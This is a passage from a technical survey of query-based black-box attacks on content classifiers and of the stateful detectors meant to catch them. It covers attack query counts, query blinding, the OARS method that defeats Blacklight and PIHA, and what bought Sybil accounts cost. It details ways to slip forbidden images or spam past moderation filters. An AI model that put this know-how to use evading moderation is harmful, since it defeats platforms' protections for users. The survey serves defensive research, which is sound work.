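The average is informative only at the boundary, because elsewhere nearly all copies get the same verdict. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. HopSkipJump needs fewer queries than the Boundary Attack largely because it uses every answer, whereas the Boundary Attack gets little information from the steps it discards. In an untargeted attack on an ImageNet network, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries. The Boundary Attack was at 31.95 after 5,000 queries and 2.71 after 20,000.

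*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate a gradient. It considers only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down, as the fast gradient sign method does. The attacker therefore only has to choose a plus or a minus for each pixel. RayS starts with all pluses and measures how far it has to go in that direction to reach the boundary. It then flips the signs in large blocks of pixels, because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign, and moves on to smaller and smaller blocks.

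For each flip, RayS sends one query in the new direction, at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier still gives the correct label, the new direction is no better, and RayS drops it. Otherwise, RayS runs a binary search to find the shorter distance.

With each pixel's change limited to 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries allowed, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images against ResNet-50, with a median of 296 queries. HopSkipJump had a lower median, 183, but succeeded on only 19.9% of images. The medians cover successful attacks only, so HopSkipJump's median reflects the easiest fifth of the images and can't be compared directly with RayS's.

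### How many queries the search takes

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran the main attacks under the same conditions, all untargeted and against ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They report the median number of queries needed to shrink the perturbation to a fixed size, measured either by its overall length (the ℓ₂ norm) or by the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). An ℓ₂ length of 10 corresponds to a typical change of 6 or 7 brightness levels out of 255.

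| Attack | Norm | Distance reached | Median total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ₂ | 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ | 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ | 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ | 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 328 |

OPT and Sign-OPT both try many random changes of direction. For each one, OPT measures the distance to the boundary, which takes a full binary search, while Sign-OPT checks only whether the boundary has come closer, which takes one query. Sign-OPT's individual results are less precise, but it needs less than a third as many queries in total.

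Query counts from different papers don't agree well. In the original HopSkipJump experiments, the attack reached a distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still far above 10 after 5,000. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, tested HopSkipJump on a different network with larger images, and the attack's mean distance was still 11.65 after 10,000 queries. Attack settings, image size and the use of means or medians could all contribute to the gap. Comparing attacks within one paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

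Nearly all these experiments also let the attacker send pixel values of any precision. Many attacks locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the brightness range, but ordinary image files have only 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change is about four thousandths. Debenedetti and colleagues had to use these coarser steps when they attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, which they found much harder to evade than the laboratory models. Their modified version of RayS reached a median distance of 32/255, four times the limit in the table, and the changes were noticeable.

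### How far the counts have fallen

Debenedetti and colleagues report that the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and that later attacks cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Query counts have continued to fall since.

*ADBA* (2024) reduced the number of queries RayS needs by comparing two candidate directions at one approximate distance instead of measuring the exact distance for each. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the starting point. Its attack, DPAttack, starts with a noise pattern whose mix of coarse and fine detail follows that of the image, which takes no queries to compute. On ResNet-50, the median distance from the original image to the boundary was 0.069 in that direction, compared with 0.533 in RayS's starting direction. The limit for success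 was 0.05, so DPAttack typically started close to it. DPAttack then flips signs in blocks that follow the shapes in the starting pattern.

All three attacks succeeded on all 200 test images within 5,000 queries:

| Attack | Year | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 2020 | 263 | 522 |
| ADBA | 2024 | 102 | 249 |
| DPAttack | 2026 | 39 | 180 |

The median fell by a factor of almost seven in six years. The mean fell by a factor of only about three because some images still take hundreds of queries. The limit of 0.05 is looser than 8/255 (about 0.031), so the 39 is not comparable to the 328 in the earlier table.

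DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services. At the same limit, the version that adapts to each image took a median of 21 to 23 queries and succeeded on between 75% and 100% of images. But these services choose from many labels, and the attack only had to change the label to any other one, so getting a forbidden image past a filter with two verdicts may well take more queries. Adversarial training still helps. DPAttack succeeded on about half of the images within 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, compared with more than 95% against the ordinary ResNet-50.

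Under the ℓ₂ norm, much of the recent reduction in queries comes from surrogate models. Xu and colleagues use the surrogates' gradients to help choose which directions to try. With two surrogates, their attack reached a mean distance of 9.91 after 2,000 queries, closer than HopSkipJump got in 10,000. Without surrogates, its mean distance after 2,000 queries was 46.60, slightly worse than HopSkipJump's 44.53. Restricting the noise to a space with fewer dimensions reduced that distance to 25.02.

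At these query counts, an attacker needs few accounts to split an attack. An attack that takes 39 queries could use a different account for each one and still need fewer accounts than the forty in the spam example.

### Why the queries resemble one another

Chen and colleagues point out that both parts of the search, the small steps and the sampling around each candidate, produce near-copies. Most of the queries come from the sampling. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) found that HopSkipJump uses about 96% of its queries to estimate directions and 4% for binary search. It sets the length of the noise in each sample to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet photograph at a distance of 10, that is about 0.00007 for the whole image, far less than one brightness level in one pixel. If the attacker saved the samples as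 ordinary image files, almost all would be identical, so an attack on a real service has to use stronger noise.

Stronger noise also makes the queries less alike, but it makes the estimated direction less accurate, because the method treats the boundary as flat, which holds only close up. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved a lower bound on how well the estimated direction matches the true one, and the error it allows grows with the square of the noise length. With less accurate directions, the attacker needs more rounds and more queries. They had already warned in 2019 that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, and gave this as a reason to design attacks that use fewer queries.

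The steps from one query to the next also form a pattern. Take three samples around the same point, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The steps between them are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random patterns with this many values are almost exactly perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is therefore close to

−‖u₂‖² / (√2‖u₂‖ × √2‖u₂‖) = −1/2.

Park and colleagues observed this value in HopSkipJump's queries, along with values of +1 and −1, which fit a binary search moving back and forth along a line. Ordinary traffic had no such peaks. However, a detector can find this pattern only if it sees the attacker's queries in sequence, and one that examines each account separately needs at least three queries from an account to compute a single angle.

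A transfer attack leaves no near-copies in the service's query log, because the service receives only the finished example. Some attacks, such as Xu and colleagues', use surrogates for hints but still query the target, so they leave near-copies, though fewer than attacks that rely on queries alone.

### The same search with text

A spammer can search for the boundary even though no message is 30% of the way from one word to another. Suppose a list of 64 word changes turns a blocked message into one that gets through. The spammer can apply the first 32 changes, then try 16 if the result passes or 48 if it is blocked, and keep halving the range. After six queries, the spammer has two messages that differ by a single word, one blocked and one delivered. The verdict may switch more than once along the list, but the search always ends at one of the switches.

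From there, the attacker can change other words one at a time to see which ones matter to the filter, much as they could by raising single pixels for the image filter at a total of 0. The attacker again needs only yes-or-no answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack on language model safeguards discussed in a later section, also relies on inputs close to the boundary.

The trial messages are near-copies too, but closeness is harder to define for text than for images. Inserting one word at the start of a message shifts every later word by one place, so a detector that compared messages position by position would find almost no match. Replacing words with synonyms changes the characters but keeps the meaning. A text detector therefore has to compare overlapping phrases, or embeddings that place messages with similar meanings close together.

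## What do extra accounts gain the attacker, and what do they cost?

Against a per-account detector, extra accounts let the attacker make more queries, because every new account starts with an empty history. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how many accounts a search uses up and how much each one costs.

### A detector with a separate memory for each account

Chen and colleagues designed the per-account detector that most later work takes as its starting point. It handles each query in four steps:

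1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns the image into an embedding of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 saved queries from the same account whose embeddings are closest to the new one, and averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack.
4. The service closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, and can delete the saved queries.

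In symbols, the detector reports an attack on query x if

(1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖₂ < τ,

where E is the encoder, x₁ to x₅₀ are the nearest saved queries, and τ is the threshold.

Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes a large share of its pixel values while leaving it the same picture to a person. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of an image and a slightly altered copy, and others of two unrelated images. Training minimised

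‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of a matching pair, and e₃ and e₄ those of an unrelated pair. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes unrelated images apart until they are at least a distance m from each other. Embeddings also take less space than images, and the service doesn't have to keep its users' pictures.

Averaging over 50 neighbours is a compromise. A larger number lets the defender raise the threshold without more false alarms, which forces the attacker to make the queries less alike, but the detector can't report anything until an account has sent that many queries. The gain from adding neighbours levelled off at about 50.

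Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of queries if someone sent it the whole training set in random order. A user who sent 1,000 such images would trigger one false detection on average, which is a lot if a single detection closes the account. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Random photographs are also an easy test, since real users often upload several shots of the same scene.

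### One detection every 51 queries

The experiments used a CIFAR-10 classifier and targeted attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.05. Both standard attacks succeeded on every image. The Boundary Attack took about 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the label-only version of NES took about 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377.

Both results follow from the number 50. The earliest query that the detector can report is an account's 51st, after which the attacker starts again with a new account and an empty memory. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, spell out the resulting limit, which is that the number of detections cannot exceed the number of queries divided by 51. For the Boundary Attack,

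14,720 / 51 ≈ 288.6,

so the detector caught the attack as often as it possibly could. The attacker lost 288 accounts and finished on the 289th.

Now suppose that the attacker stops at 50 queries per account. The same search takes

14,720 / 50 = 294.4,

or 295 accounts, and the detector never reports any of them. Avoiding detection altogether costs six more accounts than being caught every time, an increase of about 2%. Even a perfect per-account detector of this kind can't do better, because the attacker leaves before it has enough data.

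The defence thus makes the attacker use more accounts but does not stop the attack. Chen and colleagues describe it this way and assume that each account has some practical cost. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), however, argues that Sybil accounts are so cheap that an attacker can trivially break the scheme.

More efficient attacks have also reduced the number of accounts an attacker needs. DPAttack, described in the previous section, took a median of 39 queries to fool an ImageNet classifier, so a typical run would fit into one account with 11 queries to spare. DPAttack accepts any wrong label, so its task is easier than that of the attacks in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A defender could compare each query with fewer than 50 neighbours, but would then have to lower the threshold to avoid more false alarms.

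The number of accounts an attacker needs varies for other kinds of attack. Zheng and colleagues applied the detector to adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker repurposes someone else's classifier, for example by using a classifier of everyday objects to sort medical images. In one test, an attack on the target alone took 43,680 queries and triggered 805 detections. Preparing the attack on a surrogate model first reduced this to 4,680 queries and 78 detections, with almost the same accuracy. Defences against model stealing, where the attacker copies a classifier by querying it, can force the attacker to create as many as 65 accounts per stolen model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

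### Making the queries less alike

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to send queries that don't resemble one another. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. The attacker sends an altered copy of each image, chosen so that the classifier probably gives it the same verdict as the original. The alteration has to be large enough to evade the detector but small enough to leave the verdict unchanged.

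The researchers tried simple alterations, such as changes in brightness, and a neural network trained to produce varied copies. They also tested a hybrid attack, which trained a surrogate model on the answers to widely spaced queries. The last column of the table shows how many accounts each attack would take at 50 queries per account.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Detections | Queries per detection | Accounts at 50 queries each |
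|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 | 295 |
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 | 6,504 |
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 | 270 |
| NES, learned alterations | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 | 268 |
| Hybrid with surrogate | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 | 164 |

With small brightness changes, the detector still reported an attack every 51 queries. Larger changes made the gradient estimates less precise, so the search took more queries and detections rose to 481.

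Learned alterations worked better, and with them the earlier advice to stop at 50 queries per account no longer holds, provided that the only penalty for being caught is losing the account. An attacker who uses each account until the service closes it loses 97 accounts and finishes on the 98th, whereas one who stops at 50 queries needs 268. The encoder provides most of the remaining protection. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of raw pixels, the same attack triggered only 12 detections.

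The 97 is an average over successful attacks, so it leaves out the accounts lost on the 24% of images where the attack failed. This matters even more for the hybrid attack, which had the fewest detections but a success rate of only 14%. If its failed attempts lost as many accounts as its successful ones, it lost about 586 accounts per success. It was also the only untargeted attack in the table.

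The detector can leak information, because each time an account is closed, the attacker learns that its last query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits per account this way, and would probably need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the encoder to fool it. The service can reduce the leak by delaying closures. If it closes accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, each closure reveals at most 4.4 bits, but a direct attack may then need only half as many accounts.

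All these results are for a service that returns only labels. When the service also returned confidence scores, Chen and colleagues found that NES could succeed against the detector with a form of blinding that estimates an image's score from the scores of more distant images.

Since the detector can't catch transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models. With such a classifier, the error rate under their strongest transfer attack on the original model fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as on unaltered images. But the error rate on unaltered images nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images, with 391 detections.

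### Waiting instead of opening accounts

A service can't store every query forever, so an attacker with one account can wait until the service deletes the earlier queries. Chen and colleagues worked out what waiting would require for their best attack, which triggered 97 detections. They assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the attacker knows in advance which queries would trigger a detection.

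If the service saves queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to pause for 100 hours each time a detection is due:

97 × 100 hours = 9,700 hours, or about 404 days.

If the service instead saves each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images. This takes about 970,000 queries in total. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price of Google's image-recognition service at the time, one adversarial example costs about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defence.

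Storing queries is cheap by comparison. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing 100 hours of queries from a user who constantly sent as many as Google allowed would cost at most $0.14 a month. Storing 10,000 queries would cost about $0.0007 a month.

These estimates apply to an attacker who uses only one account. Opening a new account has the same effect as waiting for the defence's memory of an old one to expire. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who rotated among ten accounts would finish in about 40 days, and one with 98 accounts would not have to wait at all. The defence is therefore much stronger where accounts are hard to get.

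### Blocked queries cost more than others

So far each query has counted the same, whatever the classifier's verdict. Most services respond more strongly to forbidden content than to similar images, and may suspend an account after a few flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues express the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of all queries, flagged ones included, and c₀ is the base cost of sending one. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each, such as a share of the price of a replacement account. (Flagging depends on the classifier's verdict, whereas a detection by Chen and colleagues' detector depends only on similarity.)

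In ordinary attacks, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged, because about half of all small changes near the decision boundary land on the forbidden side.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to approach the boundary from the permitted side in small steps, so that only the last step crosses it. A binary search reaches the same point in far fewer queries, but about half of them are flagged. The redesigned attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, from 4,975 to 686, but the redesigned version made about 350 times as many unflagged queries as the original.

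The table applies the formula to two of the attacks, before and after the redesign, using illustrative costs of $0.001 per query and another $0.05 per flagged query. HopSkipJump and RayS had different targets, so costs can be compared only between the two versions of each attack.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | $49.40 |
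| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.13 million | about 611 | about $1,165 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $12.53 |
| RayS, redesigned | about 390 | about 103 | about $5.54 |

For the original HopSkipJump, for example, the cost is 1,752 × $0.001 + 953 × $0.05 = $1.75 + $47.65.

The redesign more than halves the cost of RayS. It makes HopSkipJump over twenty times as expensive, because it avoids about 340 flagged queries by making more than a million extra unflagged ones. The new version of HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter (now X) that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the new version could be cheaper or more expensive.

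A compromise works well for RayS. If the attacker takes large steps first and then small ones, and stops as soon as the distance has clearly improved, the attack makes 1.77 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 8% fewer unflagged ones. It therefore costs less than the original, whatever the price of each kind of query.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. That is surely true if they all come from one account, but less clear if they are spread across hundreds of accounts.

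### Two limits on each account

A service can limit flagged queries as well as similar ones. Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published policy, under which an account loses the ability to post for one day after seven violations. In their test on the commercial nudity detector, the original RayS made 172 flagged queries and the redesigned version made 79. At seven per account, the original attack would need about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. This estimate assumes an account is unusable after seven violations, but the first restriction lasts only a day, so a patient attacker could use fewer accounts.

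Applying both limits to the attacks in the table above gives these numbers of accounts. Only the larger number in each row matters.

| Attack | Accounts at 50 queries each | Accounts at 7 flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 36 | 137 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 22,700 | 88 |
| RayS | 7 | 35 |
| RayS, redesigned | 8 | 15 |

The limit on flagged queries is the stricter of the two for every attack except the redesigned HopSkipJump, whose million small steps a similarity detector would easily catch. Debenedetti and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid flagged queries and did not consider such detectors. If a service used both limits, the attacker would find it harder to reduce one kind of query by making more of the other, but fifteen accounts would still be enough for the redesigned RayS.

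The spammer with forty messages shows why a service might want both. The spammer could have sent all forty near-copies from one account without triggering a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. But the filter blocked thirty-eight of them, so a limit of seven blocked messages would have stopped that account early.

Ordinary rate limits can matter as well. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, criticise the redesigned attacks for treating unflagged queries as free. X allows 2,400 posts per account per day, and Salmani and colleagues assume that it suspends an account after ten violations. They estimate that the redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the unflagged ones would require about 400 if the attacker opened a new account on reaching each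 daily limit. (With only 10 accounts, the attacker would need about six weeks.)

Their attacks take as an input the ratio of a flagged query's cost to an unflagged query's. At a ratio of 2, the search is close to an ordinary binary search, and as the ratio grows, it does more to avoid flagged queries. The change hardly helped at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1,000 and the same total cost, their version of HopSkipJump roughly halved the median perturbation size, from 23.72 to 12.28 on one network and from 22.46 to 10.74 on another. It also outperformed the earlier redesign when only flagged queries counted. Attackers can therefore succeed with fewer flagged queries than Debenedetti and colleagues reported, and a defender who relied on those counts would overestimate the attacker's costs.

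### What an account costs

Most online platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and attackers can pay sellers to complete this step for fake accounts. This fee is one part of what an account costs. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the fee daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

In the year to July 2025, the average prices differed widely by country, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The table multiplies four of these averages by each of three account counts from above: 12 for the redesigned RayS, 98 for NES with learned alterations, and 295 for a Boundary Attack that is never detected.

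| Country | Average price per verification | 12 accounts | 98 accounts | 295 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $0.10 | $1.20 | $9.80 | $29.50 |
| US | $0.26 | $3.12 | $25.48 | $76.70 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $38.88 | $317.52 | $955.80 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $59.16 | $483.14 | $1,454.35 |

A per-account detector that forces the attacker to use 98 accounts adds about $25 at US prices, and almost $500 at Japanese prices, to an attack that already costs about $20 in query fees. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, so a policy unrelated to machine learning can make the same detector nearly twenty times as expensive to defeat. However, the attacker may be able to choose the country, because on many platforms an account registered in one country works just as well in another.

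The figures are rough averages over very different platforms, with global averages ranging from $0.08 for some large social networks to $1.02 for WhatsApp. They cover only the phone check, so a service that also requires a payment card or an identity document will be more expensive to attack. Some purchases also fail. In the Cambridge team's tests, verification for US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, each working account would cost almost five times the listed price if the buyer paid for failures too.

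Other considerations push the price down. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that one phone number can often support several accounts, so an attacker may not pay for a number each time. An estimate that prices every account separately is then too high by a factor of up to

(K + c) / (S/m + c),

where K is the cheapest way to verify a single account, S the price of a phone number that supports m accounts, and c the costs that every account incurs separately. Maleki and colleagues used prices that an earlier study of Google accounts collected in 2013 and 2014. With K = $0.14, S = $0.14, m = 5 and c = $0.0057, an account costs $0.1457 on its own but only $0.0337 with a shared number, so the estimate is 4.3 times too high. With S = $0.42, it is 1.6 times too high. Replacing the old verification price with the Cambridge averages for the US and the UK gives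 a range of about 1.2 to 4.3. These results mix prices from different years, since nobody has published a complete current set.

The formula also shows that making verification more expensive can raise costs for honest users without raising them for the attacker. At the higher price for a phone number, adding one cent to the price of a single verification costs an honest newcomer one cent but costs the attacker nothing, because the attacker buys shared numbers instead. Limiting each number to three accounts works better, because it raises the attacker's bill for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, the full price without sharing, while an honest user with one account pays no more than before. At the lower price, the limit would have to be one account per number, which would inconvenience people who have good reasons to keep several accounts.

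To enforce such a limit, a service has to record which accounts share a number. Maleki and colleagues note that this record can also help a defender group accounts, although a shared number does not prove that one party controls them all.

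## How do defenders compare queries from all accounts at once?

A cross-account detector keeps one history for the whole service, so its main difficulty is the amount of traffic. Li and colleagues note that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day. A detector would have to check each new image against everything in its memory without keeping the user waiting.

The simplest design runs the per-account detector from the previous section as if all users shared one account. When Li and colleagues tried this with a store of one million small images, each check took 240 times as long as classifying the image. Comparing raw pixels is also impractical, since checking one ImageNet photograph against a million others took 23 minutes on a six-core server.

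### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, reduces each image to a short fingerprint in four steps and compares fingerprints in a fifth:

1. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value x and coarsens the result: Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋. This leaves six possible values instead of 256.
2. It lines up the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large photographs). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping segments.
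3. It combines each segment with a second secret salt and applies a one-way hash function, which turns the segment into a random-looking number. Identical segments always give the same number, but nobody can work back from the number to the segment.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. This works like a random sample, except that the same image always produces the same one.
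5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any single earlier query, whichever account sent it.

The coarsened copy serves only for the comparison, and the classifier still receives the original image.

In the image filter example, every pixel in the altered copy differs from the forbidden image by one brightness level. If pixel values are spread evenly over the scale, a change of one level moves about one pixel in 50 to a different coarse value. A segment of 20 values keeps its hash only if none of them moves, which has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About 33 of the 50 hashes should therefore match, which is enough for Blacklight to reject the copy. If every pixel differed by two levels, the probability would be 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, and only about 22 hashes would match, which is below the threshold. Real photographs have areas of even colour in which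 whole segments keep their values, so Blacklight can detect copies with larger changes than this calculation suggests.

To find matches quickly, Blacklight stores each hash in a lookup table with the query it came from. It looks up the new query's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears among the matches. Lookup time hardly depends on the size of the table, and Li and colleagues report that searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds. At 32 bytes per hash, a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, and a million fit into 2 GB. The service clears the table every day or two and picks new salts.

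Perceptual hashes, the image fingerprints that services already use to find copies of known illegal images, were less suitable. They stay the same when someone crops or recolours a picture, but they also match different photographs of the same object. One such method wrongly flagged over 10% of the images in a collection from the photo site Flickr and 67% of those in a set of video frames.

### Why switching accounts doesn't help

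In tests of five attacks on four image classifiers, Blacklight usually detected an attack after 2 to 6 queries. The published version of the paper covers eight attacks and gives a range of 2 to 9. Blacklight needed up to 42 queries to detect the Boundary Attack, which starts from an unrelated image and takes longer to produce near-copies.

Switching accounts doesn't help an attacker, because the comparison ignores who sent each query. If the forty spam messages were images, the second would already match the first. Blacklight rejects matching queries instead of closing accounts, partly because, as Li and colleagues argue, a ban seriously harms an honest user who is flagged by mistake.

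Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly all of an attack's queries. In one example, the per-account detector caught 6 of 328 queries, and the attacker got answers to the other 322. Blacklight caught over 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it caught as few as 64% on small images. When Blacklight rejected the queries it caught, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without it, all eight attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time on CIFAR-10.

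Fewer than 0.1% of the harmless test images triggered a rejection. For Flickr photographs, which resemble real uploads more closely, the rate was between 0.03% and 1.01%, depending on the subject. These figures leave out exact duplicates, which made up about 4% of the pictures for one search term. A service could return its original result for a duplicate, which would give an attacker no new information.

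Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and waits for the service to clear the table. HopSkipJump then needed 1,125 queries on average and 1,092 resets, which would take about three years if the service clears the table daily. Attacks have since become much shorter. At the same pace of about one query a day, DPAttack's median of 39 queries would take less than six weeks.

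Shorter attacks are harder to detect too. Li and colleagues simulated them by keeping only some of the queries from their recorded attacks. Blacklight detected between 89% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type, when 50 queries were left, and between 31% and 100% when 10 were left. A real attacker limited to ten queries would choose them differently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### What a rejection reveals

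A detector that rejects similar queries is itself a classifier whose decisions the attacker can see. It rejects only queries that are too close to an earlier one, so an attacker can learn roughly how different queries have to be and then search with queries that differ by slightly more.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* turned this idea into Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), an attack that can modify most existing query-based attacks. The researchers applied it to six attacks and tested them against four detectors, including Blacklight and the per-account detector. The best modified attack against each detector succeeded almost 100% of the time on several datasets, while the unmodified attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against the strongest detectors. Altering queries without using the detector's responses had not been enough to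 defeat Blacklight. The success rate stayed high when the researchers tried several changes to the detectors.

A per-account detector leaks the same kind of information, but the attacker loses an account each time. Blacklight rejects the query without banning the account, which protects honest users from unfair bans but also lets an attacker study the detector while losing only one query per rejection.

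PIHA, another of the four detectors, also compares queries from all users and rejects close matches, but its fingerprints are less sensitive to small changes. PIHA blurs the image, keeps only the hue, and records how each block of pixels compares with the blocks around it. OARS also defeated PIHA, so the weakness was not specific to how Blacklight computes fingerprints.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

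Defenders can lower the degree of similarity at which they reject queries. This forces the attacker to make queries differ more, but it also means rejecting more harmless queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* derives a limit on how well any such detector can do.

The paper starts with a simple model, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. Each harmless query is a number close to its own whole number. The detector rounds every query and reports an attack if two queries round to the same value. The attacker takes a harmless query and adds random noise with a standard deviation of β. Then

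detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit in either direction. With β = 0.5 and no false positives, the detector can catch at most 68% of the noisy copies. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% raises this limit to 71%. With β = 1, the limits are 38% and 44%. In this model, the attacker gains far more from doubling the noise than the defender gains from accepting many false alarms.

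The general result applies to detectors that turn images into features and report an attack if two sets of features are within a distance τ of each other. It assumes that the features stretch distances between images by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. If M is the average distance between two harmless images and α the false positive rate, then

τ ≤ K_U × M / (1 − α),

because a larger threshold would flag too many harmless pairs. The detector can catch a noisy copy only if the length of the noise δ is at most τ/K_L. Combining the two gives

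detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α) ).

This limit is very loose. The right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets is never smaller than M, so the theorem restricts detection only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. Real attacks use far less noise than that. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than unrelated images. The severity of the trade-off therefore has to be measured, because the theorem establishes only its direction.

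The researchers measured it for Blacklight and PIHA on samples of up to one million images from each of two collections. At any given false positive rate, detection fell as the noise grew. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01, which is between two and three brightness levels. This roughly agrees with the calculation above, in which a difference of two levels was enough to avoid a match.

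In the experiments, however, a step along a gradient estimated with more noise increased the classifier's error less. A detector could therefore still stop the attack if every noise level that avoids a match also ruins the search. OARS succeeded against these detectors, so some noise levels must have avoided a match without ruining the search.

### Looking at groups of queries

Blacklight and PIHA base each decision on the single closest match, which gives the attacker one similarity threshold to stay below. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead adds up many weaker similarities.

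Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two have very little in common. The linked queries form clusters, and each cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Suppose forty queries form a chain in which each shares 40% of its features with the one before. A detector with a 50% threshold would miss all of them, but the cluster's score is 39 × 0.4 = 15.6. Two holiday photos that share 90% of their features score only 0.9.

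A statistical test then picks out clusters with unusually high scores. A neural network examines the shape of those with more than 15 queries, because attacks tend to produce a tree, with many samples around one point, then a step to the next point and more samples there. The detector keeps only the 20 highest-scoring clusters in memory and moves the others to disk. It clears everything once a day.

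Li, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on four sets of images: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and celebrity faces. Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. The table shows averages for the three detectors they compared and results from a separate test on frames from face videos.

| Measure | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
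| Queries before detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| False positive rate on video frames | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |
| Success rate of attacks using OARS | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

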